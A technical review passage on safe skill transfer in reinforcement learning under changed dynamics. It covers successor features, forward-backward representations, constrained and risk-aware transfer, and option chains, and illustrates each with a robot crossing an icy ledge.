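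Abdolshah and colleagues studied a single change in dynamics. If conditions drift back and forth, an agent that overwrites its old features loses features it may need again. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) tested this in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*. In their simulated building, a random action sometimes replaced the one the agent chose, with a probability that rose and fell along a noisy wave. They also tested walking machines whose mass changed every ten episodes.

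Their agent keeps several copies of its successor features in a chain. The first copy learns from each new experience. Every copy also moves towards its neighbours, and copies further down the chain move more slowly. The slower copies retain what the agent learned under earlier conditions and pull the first copy back towards it. This earned higher returns than applying the same chain to ordinary action values. Methods that protect old knowledge also did better than methods that reset part of the network to make room for new learning. This is a reason for the robot to stop using the ledge walk in winter but keep it stored. However, all the changes were gradual, so the results may not apply to a ledge that ices over in one night.

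### Storing a skill for several sets of dynamics

A robot that knows about the ice should be able to use that knowledge when it scores a stored skill. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) make this possible by giving the dynamics their own weights. They assume that every environment is a mixture of a few basic sets of dynamics. For the ledge, one set could be dry rock and the other ice, and an equal mixture would have a 0.0105 chance of a fall per step.

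The stored skill is then a table, τ, with a row for each basic set of dynamics and a column for each reward feature. If m holds the mixture weights for the new environment, the score is

$$Q(s,a)=m^\top\tau(s,a)\,w$$

The agent can change m and w independently and score the skill for a combination it has never met.

The formula is exact only if the new dynamics match those under which the agent learned τ. Otherwise the new dynamics apply to the first transition, and the old ones to everything after it. Suppose the robot learned τ on the dry ledge and then receives the correct weights for ice. The first step has a 0.02 chance of a fall, but the remaining nine get their dry-day score of 8.57:

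$$-0.1-0.02\times 50+0.98\times 8.57\approx 7.3$$

The detour scores 7.0, so the robot still picks the ledge. It has accurate information about the ice but uses it for only one step out of ten.

Nikulski and colleagues bound the loss this can cause. Let κ_j limit the L1 distance between the new dynamics and those of stored task j, and let ρ be the largest error in the learned tables. The loss, compared with the best policy for the new task, is at most

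$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big[\phi_{\max}\min_j\Big(\|w-w_j\|+\frac{\kappa_j}{1-\gamma}\|w_j\|\Big)+\frac{\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\|w\|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_j\kappa_j+\|w\|\rho\Big]$$

The term ‖w − w_j‖ measures the difference in reward weights, as in the bound of Barreto and colleagues. The term κ_j‖w_j‖/(1−γ) accounts for the loss from using a policy suited to slightly different dynamics. Both terms are inside the same minimum over stored tasks, so the library needs a single task that is close to the new one in both reward and dynamics.

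The term with max κ_j comes from applying the new dynamics to only the first transition. It depends on the stored task whose dynamics differ most from the new ones, because GPI takes the highest score and any stored task can supply it. Adding a suitable skill therefore doesn't protect the agent from an unsuitable one that scores too high. Suppose the robot adds a skill learned on ice that takes the detour. That skill correctly scores 7.0, but the dry-day skill still scores 7.3 for the ledge, so GPI chooses the ledge.

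The last term, ‖w‖ρ, is ordinary learning error. If every stored task has the new dynamics, all the κ_j are zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one.

The factor in front of max κ_j makes the bound very loose. With γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of about ten steps, the term reaches the largest possible difference between two policies once κ is about 0.011, and the ice has an L1 distance of 0.038. An agent can reduce the problem by querying the learned network with dynamics close to the new ones, since the network takes the stored task's weights as an input. The guarantee then depends on how well the network generalizes to dynamics it didn't train on.

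### The 3-by-4 grid

Nikulski and colleagues tested the method on a textbook three-by-four grid. One square is blocked, one ends the episode with a reward of 1, and another ends it with −1. Each step carries a small penalty. The agent moves in its intended direction with some probability and otherwise slides to one side. When it slides often, the best policy takes a longer path to stay away from the −1 square, as the robot should on ice.

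The full method and the baseline were trained in the same four environments, which combined two probabilities of moving as intended, 0.65 and 0.95, with two step penalties, 0.02 and 0.2. The baseline, a universal successor feature approximator (USFA), is a network that represents successor features for many policies but has no input for the dynamics. Two reduced versions of the new method were also trained, one with only the step penalty varying and the other with only the dynamics varying.

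The researchers then tested all four on 620 combinations of probability and penalty. *Policy accuracy* is the share of states in which the agent takes the best action.

| Method | Mean error in action values | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Trained on varied dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |
| Trained on varied rewards only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| USFA baseline | 0.131 | 86.7% |

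USFA's value estimates were most accurate when the probability was slightly below 0.8, close to the average of the two probabilities used in training. USFA was trained on both slippery and firm conditions but could not distinguish them, so it learned estimates suited to conditions in between.

The version trained only on varied dynamics had the worst value estimates but the second-best accuracy. Its errors often left the ranking of actions intact, and choosing the best action requires only the ranking. Staying within a cost limit requires accurate estimates too. For example, a robot that must keep its risk under 2% needs a correct estimate of that risk.

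The test was also easy in two respects. Every probability lay within the range seen in training, and the agent received the true dynamics and reward weights, so it never had to detect a change. In a smaller experiment, the agent estimated the dynamics and weights from its own experience. Over the first 50 steps, it adapted in all the new environments, while USFA adapted in only some. Nikulski and colleagues also took the features and the basic dynamics as given. Any finite environment fits the mixture assumption if the list of basic dynamics is long enough, but a short list may not exist for a robot moving through continuous space.

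### Why forward-backward representations average

Successor features require features that someone has chosen or that an algorithm has learned. *Forward-backward representations* learn them from recorded transitions without rewards. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and why it fails when the transitions come from several environments.

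The method predicts how much discounted time an agent will spend in each future state. A forward network F takes the current state, an action and a vector z that represents a policy. A backward network B takes a possible future state s⁺. Their product, F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s⁺), estimates the discounted time spent at s⁺ relative to how often that state appears in the data. To get z for a new reward, the agent averages B over recorded states, weighting each by its reward. It then takes the action that maximizes F(s,a,z)ᵀz. B serves as the features and F as the successor features.

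F's input doesn't identify the environment, so F can't make a separate prediction for each one. Training minimizes squared error, and when the same state and action lead to different places in different environments, the single prediction with the smallest error is the average.

The robot's mistake depends on how much of its data comes from icy days. Suppose half of its recorded steps at every point on the ledge come from dry days and half from icy ones. The learned chance of a fall is then 0.0105 per step, which gives the ledge a score of 3.0, while the true score is 8.4 on dry days and −1.9 on icy ones. The robot would take the detour every day, including dry days, when the ledge is better. If only one recorded step in twenty came from an icy day, the ledge would score 7.8 and the robot would take it every day, including icy days.

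Bobrin and colleagues show the same effect in a small grid where walls and doors move. Most policy vectors produced the same, correct action at a given state when they trained on one layout at a time, but mixing the layouts made the vectors produce conflicting actions, and the resulting policy was poor even in layouts from the training data. In a larger four-room grid, the standard method's policy directed the agent to walk through walls. They also prove a bound in which the best achievable worst-case error can't fall as the data covers more environments, though extra data may reduce the error from limited samples.

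### Inferring the dynamics first

Belief-FB adds an estimate of the current dynamics to the forward network's input. To produce this estimate, a transformer compresses an unordered set of reward-free transitions into a vector h. It learns this encoding by using h to predict next states. The forward network can then average over environments with similar h and treat the others separately.

A second version, Rotation-FB, also draws policy vectors from near h during training, instead of from all directions as the standard method does, so that policies for different dynamics occupy different regions. A theorem shows that the worst-case error then depends on the size of the largest group of environments instead of the total number of environments. However, the theorem assumes that each group has its own parameters, which isn't strictly true of a shared network.

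Each of four tests varied one thing: the layout of four connected rooms, the layout of a maze, the direction of the wind against a walking machine, or the friction in Scene, a task from the OGBench benchmark. Training winds came from three quarters of the circle and unseen winds from the remaining quarter. Training friction ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 and unseen friction from 0.1 to 0.3. Each cell below gives the score on seen dynamics, then on unseen ones. The four-room figures are success rates, and the wind figures are returns for moving forward.

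| Method | Four rooms | Maze | Wind | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forward-backward | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| Contextual-FB | 0.35 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 450 / 350 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Environment label | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
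| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

HILP learns a map of states in which distance reflects travel time. Contextual-FB uses classifiers to estimate whether a transition comes from the training or the test environment and adjusts the reward accordingly.

The most informative comparison is the "Environment label" row, where the agent received a code for its training environment. It had the best score on seen dynamics in all four tests, but its performance collapsed on unseen dynamics because none of the codes it had learned applied. A skill library that files each skill under a named condition has the same weakness when it is used in a condition nobody named. Belief-FB and Rotation-FB can place a new environment near similar ones. In the wind test, the vectors h formed a circle on which position matched wind direction, including directions absent from training.

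Rotation-FB still lost between 14% and 38% of its score on unseen dynamics, and it failed about four in ten attempts in the unseen rooms. Under lower friction, the change most like ice, Belief-FB scored only slightly higher than Contextual-FB (0.45 ± 0.06 versus 0.40 ± 0.07).

Before each test, the agents also received a record of random exploration in the new environment. In the room and maze tests, performance was poor when this record was shorter than 100 steps. A robot that spent 100 steps on the icy ledge would have an 87% chance of falling before it had enough data to choose the detour. Bobrin and colleagues list the reliance on random exploration as a limitation, mainly because such exploration may miss the states that distinguish one environment from another. Their setting also keeps the dynamics fixed within an episode, so it doesn't cover a ledge that freezes while the robot is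 crossing.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) takes a related approach to hidden changes in mass and damping. It adds a recurrent network so that the agent can use its recent history when it acts.

### High scores and broken limits

None of these studies measures safety. Nikulski and colleagues report accuracy, value errors and return, and the others report return or success. In Abdolshah and colleagues' maze, an agent loses 50 points for each obstacle it hits and 1 point for each step, so an agent that hits one obstacle can have the same return as one that takes 50 extra steps.

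Even a robot with perfect knowledge of the dynamics can exceed its risk limit if it chooses by score. If the chance of a fall on the ledge is 0.003 per step, correct successor features give the ledge a score of 7.2 and the detour 7.0, so GPI picks the ledge. But the risk per crossing is then 3.0%, and the limit is 2%. GPI picks the ledge even though it exceeds the limit whenever the chance of a fall per step is between about 0.0020 and 0.0034.

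The third entry of the successor features is the expected number of falls, which the limit restricts, so a robot could check it before comparing scores. Versions of GPI with constraints or risk terms build on this separation of falls from scores. On ice, however, a robot with dry-day features would check 0.010 expected falls against a limit of 0.02 and approve a crossing whose true risk is 0.183.

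## Safety constraints and risk measures in successor-feature transfer

Two methods account for safety when re-scoring stored skills. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares each skill's predicted cost with a limit. *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues, 2021) lowers the score of any skill whose results vary widely from run to run. Both methods estimate danger from stored predictions, so a change in the dynamics can make both the safety check and the score wrong.

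### Giving cost its own weights

The robot's score has so far included a penalty of 50 points per fall. Someone chose that number by hand, and it was too low to keep the robot off a ledge with a 3.0% risk. Feng and colleagues separate falls from the reward. Their method, SFT-CoP, applies two weight vectors to the same stored successor features ψ, with w_r for reward and w_c for safety:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w_r,\qquad Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w_c$$

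The safety constraint is V_c ≥ τ, where V_c is the expected safety total from the current state and higher values are safer. For the ledge, each fall counts as −1 and τ is −0.02, which is the 2% limit with its sign reversed. The reward, V_r, is still 10 points for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step.

| Skill | Reward, V_r | Safety, V_c |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge, dry | 8.9 | −0.010 |
| Ledge, icy | 7.3 | −0.183 |
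| Detour | 7.0 | 0 |

The icy ledge now has a higher reward than the detour, so only the constraint can keep the robot off it. SFT-CoP enforces the constraint by applying GPI to a weighted sum:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\big[Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_c^{\pi_i}(s,a)\big]$$

The multiplier λ is a price, here the number of reward points that the robot would give up to avoid one fall.

### Setting the price from the stored policies

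An agent could find the right price by training on the new task, but that would defeat the purpose of transfer. SFT-CoP estimates it from the skills already in the library:

$$\hat\lambda\in\arg\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_i\big[V_r^{\pi_i}(s)+\lambda\,(V_c^{\pi_i}(s)-\tau)\big]$$

The calculation starts with λ = 0 and finds the stored policy with the highest value in the brackets. It then changes the price by a step of size η:

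$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda-\eta\,(V_c-\tau)\big)$$

The weight on the constraint rises when the chosen policy breaks the limit, making V_c − τ negative, and falls when the policy satisfies the limit with a margin.

Suppose the robot has correct features for the icy ledge. When the penalty per fall is zero, the robot chooses the ledge, but the ledge's risk is 16.3 percentage points over the limit, so the penalty rises. Once the penalty exceeds 1.4 points per fall, the robot chooses the detour and the penalty gradually decreases. If the update steps shrink over time, the penalty settles at 1.4, where the two routes score equally.

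The two routes score the same when the risk penalty is 1.4. In theory, the robot should then choose between them at random, taking the icy ledge about 11% of the time so that its average risk is 2%. But the transfer rule always picks the action with the highest score, so the robot takes the ledge every time if the penalty is just below 1.4 and goes round every time if it is just above.

Feng and colleagues prove that the penalty weight converges if some mixture of the stored policies meets the safety limit. If the robot's only skill were crossing the icy ledge, the weight would rise forever without making the crossing safer. The right weight also depends on the state, so the agent re-estimates it as it moves.

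In the preprint, the update for λ uses V_r − τ instead of V_c − τ in the algorithm, the main text and the proof. This is almost certainly a misprint, since λ multiplies V_c − τ in the objective, and Feng and colleagues give the same objective on their project page for the version published in 2023. Under the printed rule, the robot's λ would stay at zero, because the ledge's reward is positive even on ice. Tighter limits led to fewer failures in the experiments, which suggests that the code used the constraint value, V_c.

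### An error bound without a term for dynamics

SFT-CoP's error bound compares the transfer policy with the best policy for the new task j, counting both reward and priced safety. Write D_r for the distance between the reward weights of task j and those of a stored task i. Write D_c for the distance between their safety weights, after multiplying each by its own task's ideal price. With λ* for a task's ideal price and λ̃ for the estimated one, the loss is at most

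$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big[\phi_{\max}(D_r+D_c)+|\tilde\lambda_j-\lambda_j^*|+(1+\tilde\lambda_j)\,\varepsilon\Big]+2\tau\,|\lambda_i^*-\lambda_j^*|$$

for whichever stored task i makes this smallest. After D_r and D_c come the error in the price and the error ε in the stored predictions, which a high price magnifies. The last term is the difference between the two tasks' ideal prices.

The bound has no term for a difference in dynamics, because Feng and colleagues define all their tasks with a single transition function. Their proof relies on this when it compares the values of two tasks, as does the proof by Barreto and colleagues. On ice, ε would grow, but that comparison would also fail, so the bound wouldn't hold even with the larger ε.

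Nikulski and colleagues' bound includes terms for changed dynamics but no safety limit. When they published it in September 2026, they knew of no earlier guarantee for successor features that allowed both reward and dynamics to differ. Their terms could probably carry over to SFT-CoP, because adding a weighted safety term to the reward gives another weighted reward. But a small loss in combined value would not show that the agent had stayed within its safety limit. With a safety weight of 1.4, the icy ledge has the same combined value as the risk-free detour, despite its 18.3% risk.

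### The ledge with dry-day features

A robot that still uses its dry-day features estimates that the icy ledge is within the 2% risk limit, so it estimates a penalty for risk of zero. It then compares only the rewards, 8.9 for the ledge and 7.0 for the alternative, and takes the ledge, where the true risk is 18.3%.

Giving the robot the correct penalty for ice wouldn't change its choice. At 1.4 points per fall, the stored estimate of 0.010 falls lowers the ledge's score by only 0.014 points. As with the hand-set penalty, the robot would choose the detour only if the penalty were above 191 points per fall.

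More data from dry days wouldn't help either. Feng and colleagues estimate V_r and V_c by averaging over runs in the source tasks. They prove that the estimated Lagrange multiplier becomes accurate as the number of runs grows, provided that the averages are unbiased for the new task. After the ledge freezes, the dry-day averages are biased, so extra runs only make the estimate settle on the wrong value.

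A robot could add a margin to the stored risk before checking it, but only if it knew that there might be ice and how large the change could be. For this ice, the bound for short skills adds up to 19 percentage points, so the ledge fails the check.

### Tests in three simulated environments

Feng and colleagues tested SFT-CoP in three environments. Two were the four rooms and the robot arm that Barreto and colleagues had used, with unsafe areas added. In the third, a robot crosses a room with two traps. The last column below shows the cost limit divided by the cost of one unsafe event.

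| Environment | Training tasks | Steps per task | Cost of an unsafe event | Limit on discounted cost | Unsafe events allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 128 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Room with traps | 4 | 200,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The tasks had the same physics but different rewards. In the room with traps, one button was safe to reach and another lay inside a trap. The button in the trap was worth more in two of the four tasks.

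In learning curves over ten runs, SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods, which included ordinary successor features with the cost added to the reward. CPO and primal-dual Q-learning, two safe-learning methods without transfer, did not converge in the steps available. On the arm, CPO needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy.

Further tests in the four rooms separated the effects of the multiplier and the transfer rule. Failures increased when the researchers fixed λ at 0 or 1 instead of estimating it, and when they estimated it less often. When they kept the multiplier but removed the transfer rule, failures stayed similar while rewards dropped, so most of the safety came from the multiplier. Many of the remaining failures came from random exploration, since failures almost stopped once the researchers turned exploration off after task 64.

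### Penalizing variable results

Gimelfarb and colleagues keep a single reward but subtract a penalty for variance. Alongside ψ, their agent stores Σ, the covariance matrix of the accumulated features. This matrix records how much each feature's total varies between runs and which totals vary together. The score for new weights is

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w+\frac{\beta}{2}\,w^\top\Sigma^\pi(s,a)\,w$$

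where a negative β makes the agent averse to risk. The agent learns Σ from the squared errors in its successor-feature predictions, or from histograms of the feature totals when it uses a neural network. As with ψ, it can apply Σ to a new task by changing w.

With the original penalty of 50 points per fall, the dry ledge has an average score of 8.4 and a variance of about 35. At β = −0.05, its penalized score is 7.5, and the robot takes the ledge. At β = −0.1, the score is 6.7, and the robot takes the detour.

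The formula approximates the *entropic utility*, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where R is the total reward. The exact utility gives rare disasters more weight. For the dry ledge at β = −0.05, it is about 5.6, so an agent using the exact utility would take the detour, while one using the approximation would take the ledge. Gimelfarb and colleagues use the approximation because they ran into numerical problems with the exact calculation, and they report that the approximation worked well in their tests.

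A five-by-five grid example shows why the risk penalty must apply when the agent re-scores a skill. The agent had two stored policies, each the best risk-averse policy for its own task. It took a hazardous route when it scored them on a new task by average reward alone, but combined parts of both into a safe policy when the scores included risk.

In this version of the four rooms, a trap had a 5% chance of going off on each step the agent spent in it. If it went off, the agent lost 2 points and the episode ended. Over 128 tasks and 30 runs, failures per task fell for the risk-averse agent and rose slightly for the ordinary one. Increasing risk aversion by lowering β from 0 to −4 reduced total reward by about 25%, compared with about 75% for a risk-averse method that reused policies without successor features.

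In the robot arm experiment, some targets lay inside circles where each step had a 3.5% chance of a 3-point penalty. The expected penalty was 0.105 points per step, less than the 0.24 points gained by moving from the edge to the centre. An agent that maximizes average reward should therefore enter the circles, and the ordinary agent did. The risk-averse agent usually stayed at the edge and incurred far fewer penalties. On new targets, it incurred slightly more penalties than a risk-averse agent without successor features, but that agent often failed to reach the target.

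Feng and colleagues compared a safety constraint with a variance penalty. In their main tests, each trap had a fixed cost, which adds little variance, so the variance penalty did little to discourage the agent from entering traps. When the traps went off at random, both methods were about equally safe. The variance penalty also made the agent avoid harmless randomness, such as objects that gave a positive reward 5% of the time.

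### Low variance and wrong dynamics

Return variance measures *aleatory* uncertainty, the randomness that remains when the agent knows the dynamics. A robot that knows its exact chance of falling still can't predict whether it will fall on the next crossing. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the dynamics, such as whether the chance of falling is 0.001 or 0.02 per step. Gimelfarb and colleagues say their method is intended for aleatory uncertainty.

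When the ledge freezes, the true variance of its score rises from about 35 to about 530, but the stored estimate stays at 35. A robot using features learned on dry days therefore makes the same choice on icy days as on dry ones at any given β. Risk aversion strong enough to keep it off the icy ledge would also keep it off the dry ledge.

Changed dynamics don't necessarily increase the variance. If a worn wheel makes the robot drift sideways by the same amount on every step, it might always go off the ledge at the seventh step. Every crossing would then have the same result, so the variance would be zero, and even a perfect estimate of it would give no warning of the fall.

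### Constrained transfer after 2022

A brief search found no later study that tests constrained successor-feature transfer under changed dynamics. The closest recent method is SafeDSR, which Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) present in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*. They trained an agent to reach a goal around a patch of costly cells, then changed the patch's shape but kept the dynamics fixed. The agent adapted quickly after relearning only the reward and cost weights.

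SafeDSR adjusts its penalty weight after each episode, using the cost the agent actually incurred. Falls on the ice would therefore raise the weight, whereas the stored predictions in SFT-CoP can't respond to them. But if the robot kept its dry-day features and each fall added about one point, the weight would take more than 1,100 crossings to pass 191, and the robot would fall about 215 times before then.

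*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) addresses changed dynamics. It points out that earlier work made transfer safe only if the new environment preserved the dynamics relevant to safety. The abstract describes moving a safe agent from a controlled environment to the real world and doesn't mention successor features.

Outside constrained learning, *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a test in which a barrier moved. Agents that had learned a step-by-step model of the dynamics could update it as soon as they encountered the change, and they needed fewer samples than for the original task. Two methods that stored only long-run predictions did not adapt in this way. However, even the agents that adapted followed their old route until they reached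 the barrier. The robot on the ledge might similarly discover the ice only by falling.

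## Option libraries and the states where a skill may start

Successor features store predictions about a policy, while an *option* stores the behaviour itself and rules for when it may start and when it stops. Like those predictions, the rules depend on how the environment responds to the agent.

### The three parts of an option

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The *initiation set* I, or start set, contains the states where the agent may choose the option. The policy π picks the actions while the option runs. The stopping rule β(s) gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s.

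One example of an option is docking a robot with its battery charger. The option may start wherever the robot can see the charger, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. Its policy therefore has to cover only the states in which the charger is in sight.

All three parts take the state as input, but not the dynamics. If the dynamics change in a way the state doesn't record, the option runs as before, and each part can fail.

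**After the environment changes, a skill's stored start set can include states that are no longer safe.** The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains that in skill chaining, a method for learning options in sequence, the start set contains the states from which an option is likely to reach its goal. Which states qualify depends on the dynamics, and this is also true if the set contains the states from which the risk does not exceed a limit. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge with ten positions, the last of which is one step from the end. If it has n steps left and a chance q of falling on each, its risk is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With a 2% limit and q = 0.001, it may start up to 20 steps from the end, so all ten positions qualify. If the ledge is icy and q = 0.02, only the last position qualifies, but a robot that uses the stored start set will still start from any of the ten.

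A change can make the policy lead to new states. If a wheel wears down, the docking robot may drift sideways until the charger is out of view, where nobody has defined its policy. The stopping rule in the example handles this case, because losing sight of the charger ends the option. The rule doesn't help when the change leaves the robot in familiar states. On the icy ledge, the robot has been in every position before, up to the moment it falls.

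**The stopping rule triggers late or never.** Suppose a robot approaches a mark 100 cm away in 10 cm steps and stops when it is within 3 cm of the mark. On a polished floor each step carries it 15 cm, so it goes from 90 cm to 105 cm without coming within 3 cm of the mark, and keeps going. A rule that stops it at or beyond the mark would halt it, but 5 cm too far.

A time limit would at least end the option. A rule that depends only on the current state can't include one, so Sutton and colleagues also allow *semi-Markov* options, whose decisions may depend on everything that has happened since the option began. A time limit also limits how much cost a change in dynamics can add during one run.

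### Chains of options

An agent gets longer behaviour by running options in sequence, and each option must end inside the next one's start set. If option a ends outside the start set of option b, the combined option, which Sutton and colleagues call ab, ends without running b. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that termination alone doesn't establish that a skill had its intended effect. Skill chaining works backwards from the goal, making the start set of the last option the target of the one before it. Each connection depends on the dynamics under which the agent learned it.

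An agent can plan with options by storing a model that predicts where each option will end, then treating the option much like a single action. Suppose the robot has to approach the ledge, cross it and open a door on the far side. On a dry day, the approach ends in the crossing's start set 99% of the time, the crossing succeeds 99.0% of the time, and the door opens 98% of the time. Ice makes the robot slide past its stopping point, so the approach ends in that set only 80% of the time. The crossing succeeds 81.7% of the time, and the door still opens 98% of the time.

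| Outcome | Prediction from dry-day models | True probability on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops before the ledge | 1% | 20% |
| Robot falls | 1% | 15% |
| Door doesn't open | 2% | 1% |
| Robot completes the task | 96% | 64% |

The planner multiplies three stored numbers and gets 96%. The calculation doesn't compare where the approach used to end with where it ends now. If engineers retested only the crossing and corrected its model, the prediction would drop to 79%, which is still 15 points too high because the approach has changed too.

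The runs that stop before the ledge are harmless only because the robot checks that its state is in the start set before crossing. If it began the crossing from wherever the approach left it, some of those runs might also end in falls.

Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can improve on its plan by interrupting an option when it estimates that another has a higher value. On the icy ledge, interruption protects the robot no better than GPI, which chooses again at every step, because both rely on values estimated on dry days.

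### How much success robots lose between skills

Chains of skills can fail even when the dynamics stay the same. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that performs household tasks such as opening a drawer and then placing a bowl on a plate. Each skill is a separate policy that imitates demonstrations. Between skills, the arm returns to its home position, but drawers and objects stay where the previous skill left them.

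The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when started from their usual positions. In the ten worst three-skill chains, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% completed the first two and 7.6% completed all three. These chains were selected for their low success, so the figures overstate how bad the problem usually is.

The researchers then used the simulator to restore parts of the scene. Restoring only the arm raised full-chain success from 9.8% to 13.2%, which is within the noise. Restoring the arm and the drawers raised it to 21.2%, and restoring the arm and the secondary objects raised it to 26.8%. Restoring everything raised it to 51.8%, close to the 49% expected from three independent skills that each succeed 79% of the time. So most of the loss came from the state of the scene at each handoff.

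A robot can't reset its surroundings the way a simulator can, so Wagh and colleagues trained one to repair them. A monitor estimates progress from camera images and raises an alarm when progress stalls. A separate policy then restores the scene, for example by closing a drawer, and the interrupted skill resumes. Full-chain success rose to 26.5%, compared with 12.9% for sending the arm home and trying again. An alarm based on surprising camera images failed because a stalled robot keeps seeing almost the same image, which is easy to predict.

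The repair works only for side effects. Closing a drawer, for example, makes matters worse if the next skill needs it open. On a real robot arm, the monitor recovered from some failures but worked poorly when it had only an external camera.

*Long-VLA* (2025) found a similar loss in a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The model performed the same subtask worse in a sequence than when the subtask started independently. Neither study changed the dynamics, but a dynamics shift could cause the same failures by changing where each skill leaves the robot and the objects around it.

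Some methods try to close these gaps in advance by training an extra policy to bridge two skills, and others by pushing the end states of one skill towards the start set of the next (*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, 2026). If the dynamics later change, the end states can move again.

### What Safe Option-Critic penalizes

The option-critic method learns the policies and stopping rules of several options at once, from reward alone. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, add a term that discourages unpredictable outcomes. It uses the *temporal-difference error* δ, which is the reward the agent receives plus the discounted value it predicts from the next state, minus the value it had predicted before acting. The *controllability* of option ω in state s is

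$$C(s,\omega)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2(s,\omega,a)\big]$$

Once the value estimates have settled, the average error is close to zero, so the average squared error is a variance. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,\omega_0)+\psi\,C(s_0,\omega_0)\big]$$

where Q is the expected reward, s₀ and ω₀ are the initial state and option, and ψ sets how much the agent avoids variation.

The agent learns this variance from its training. On the dry ledge, with the rewards used earlier for the robot, a fall on the first step would produce an error of about −58.5. Falls happen once in a thousand steps, so the average squared error is about 3.4. On ice the average would be about 68. But the penalty, like the stored variance in Gimelfarb and colleagues' method, reflects only the dry days on which the option trained.

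The main test used four connected rooms with a patch of "frozen" squares. Rewards on the patch varied at random between −15 and 15 but averaged zero, as they did on ordinary squares. The agent's actions were random with probability 0.2 everywhere, including on the patch. The experiment varied the reward but did not change the dynamics or layout after training. With ψ = 0.05, the agent learned to go around the patch, and its returns varied less between episodes.

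Jain and colleagues also tested on three Atari games. With the best ψ for each game, the average score rose from 2,285 to 2,711 in MsPacman, from 761 to 925 in Amidar and from 16,881 to 17,642 in Q\*Bert. In Q\*Bert, setting ψ to 0.15 made the agent too cautious and reduced the score to 1,478. These scores don't measure how often an agent did something unsafe.

This method's controllability term makes an option's policy safer, but not its other two parts, the stopping rule and the set of states where it may start. The term drops out of the update for the stopping rules because Jain and colleagues assume that safety is handled within each option while it runs. They also let every option start in any state, and suggest restricted start sets as future work. A chain of these options therefore lacks the check on starting states that stopped the robot before the ledge.

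### Training options for the worst dynamics

Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Options*, address changed dynamics directly by training options against an uncertainty set. Their algorithm, robust options policy iteration (ROPI), repeats three steps. The agent runs its current options in a standard version of the environment. It then evaluates them as if the least favourable dynamics in the set applied, and adjusts the policies to improve that worst-case value. The evaluation uses a pessimistic form of the temporal-difference error:

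$$\delta=r+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')-V(s)$$

The minimum applies separately at each state and action. In a pole-balancing task, the worst case may therefore be a pole that is short at one moment and long at the next, which makes training more pessimistic than any real pole requires. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a policy that small changes cannot improve, though a better policy may exist.

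They tested it on two simulated systems. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The standard pole was 0.5 metres long, and the uncertainty set contained five lengths sampled between 0.5 and 5 metres. In Acrobot, a two-link arm swings itself up. The standard mass of its upper link was 1 kg, and the set contained five masses sampled between 1 and 5 kg. The tests covered lengths from 0.5 to 5 metres and masses from 1 to 5.5 kg, so almost all the tests fell within the sampled ranges.

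A neural network trained without robustness learned both tasks but did worse as the dynamics differed more from the standard version, especially in CartPole. The robust network solved both tasks across the range of dynamics. Its two options were separate output layers, one for each task, so the experiment didn't test handoffs between options.

A simpler agent, trained only on the 0.5-metre pole in CartPole, also balanced all the longer ones without any special training. It learned two options, one that always pushed left and one that always pushed right, and a line that divided the states between them. A different pole length moved the system to slightly different states, but these were usually on the same side of the line, so the agent still pushed in the correct direction. An option that makes only coarse distinctions can therefore keep working after a change that causes a more finely tuned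 one to fail.

The study measured reward, which in CartPole is close to a measure of failure because the reward stops when the pole tips too far. In Acrobot, the reward only measures how quickly the arm reaches its target height.

### Limiting the worst tenth of outcomes

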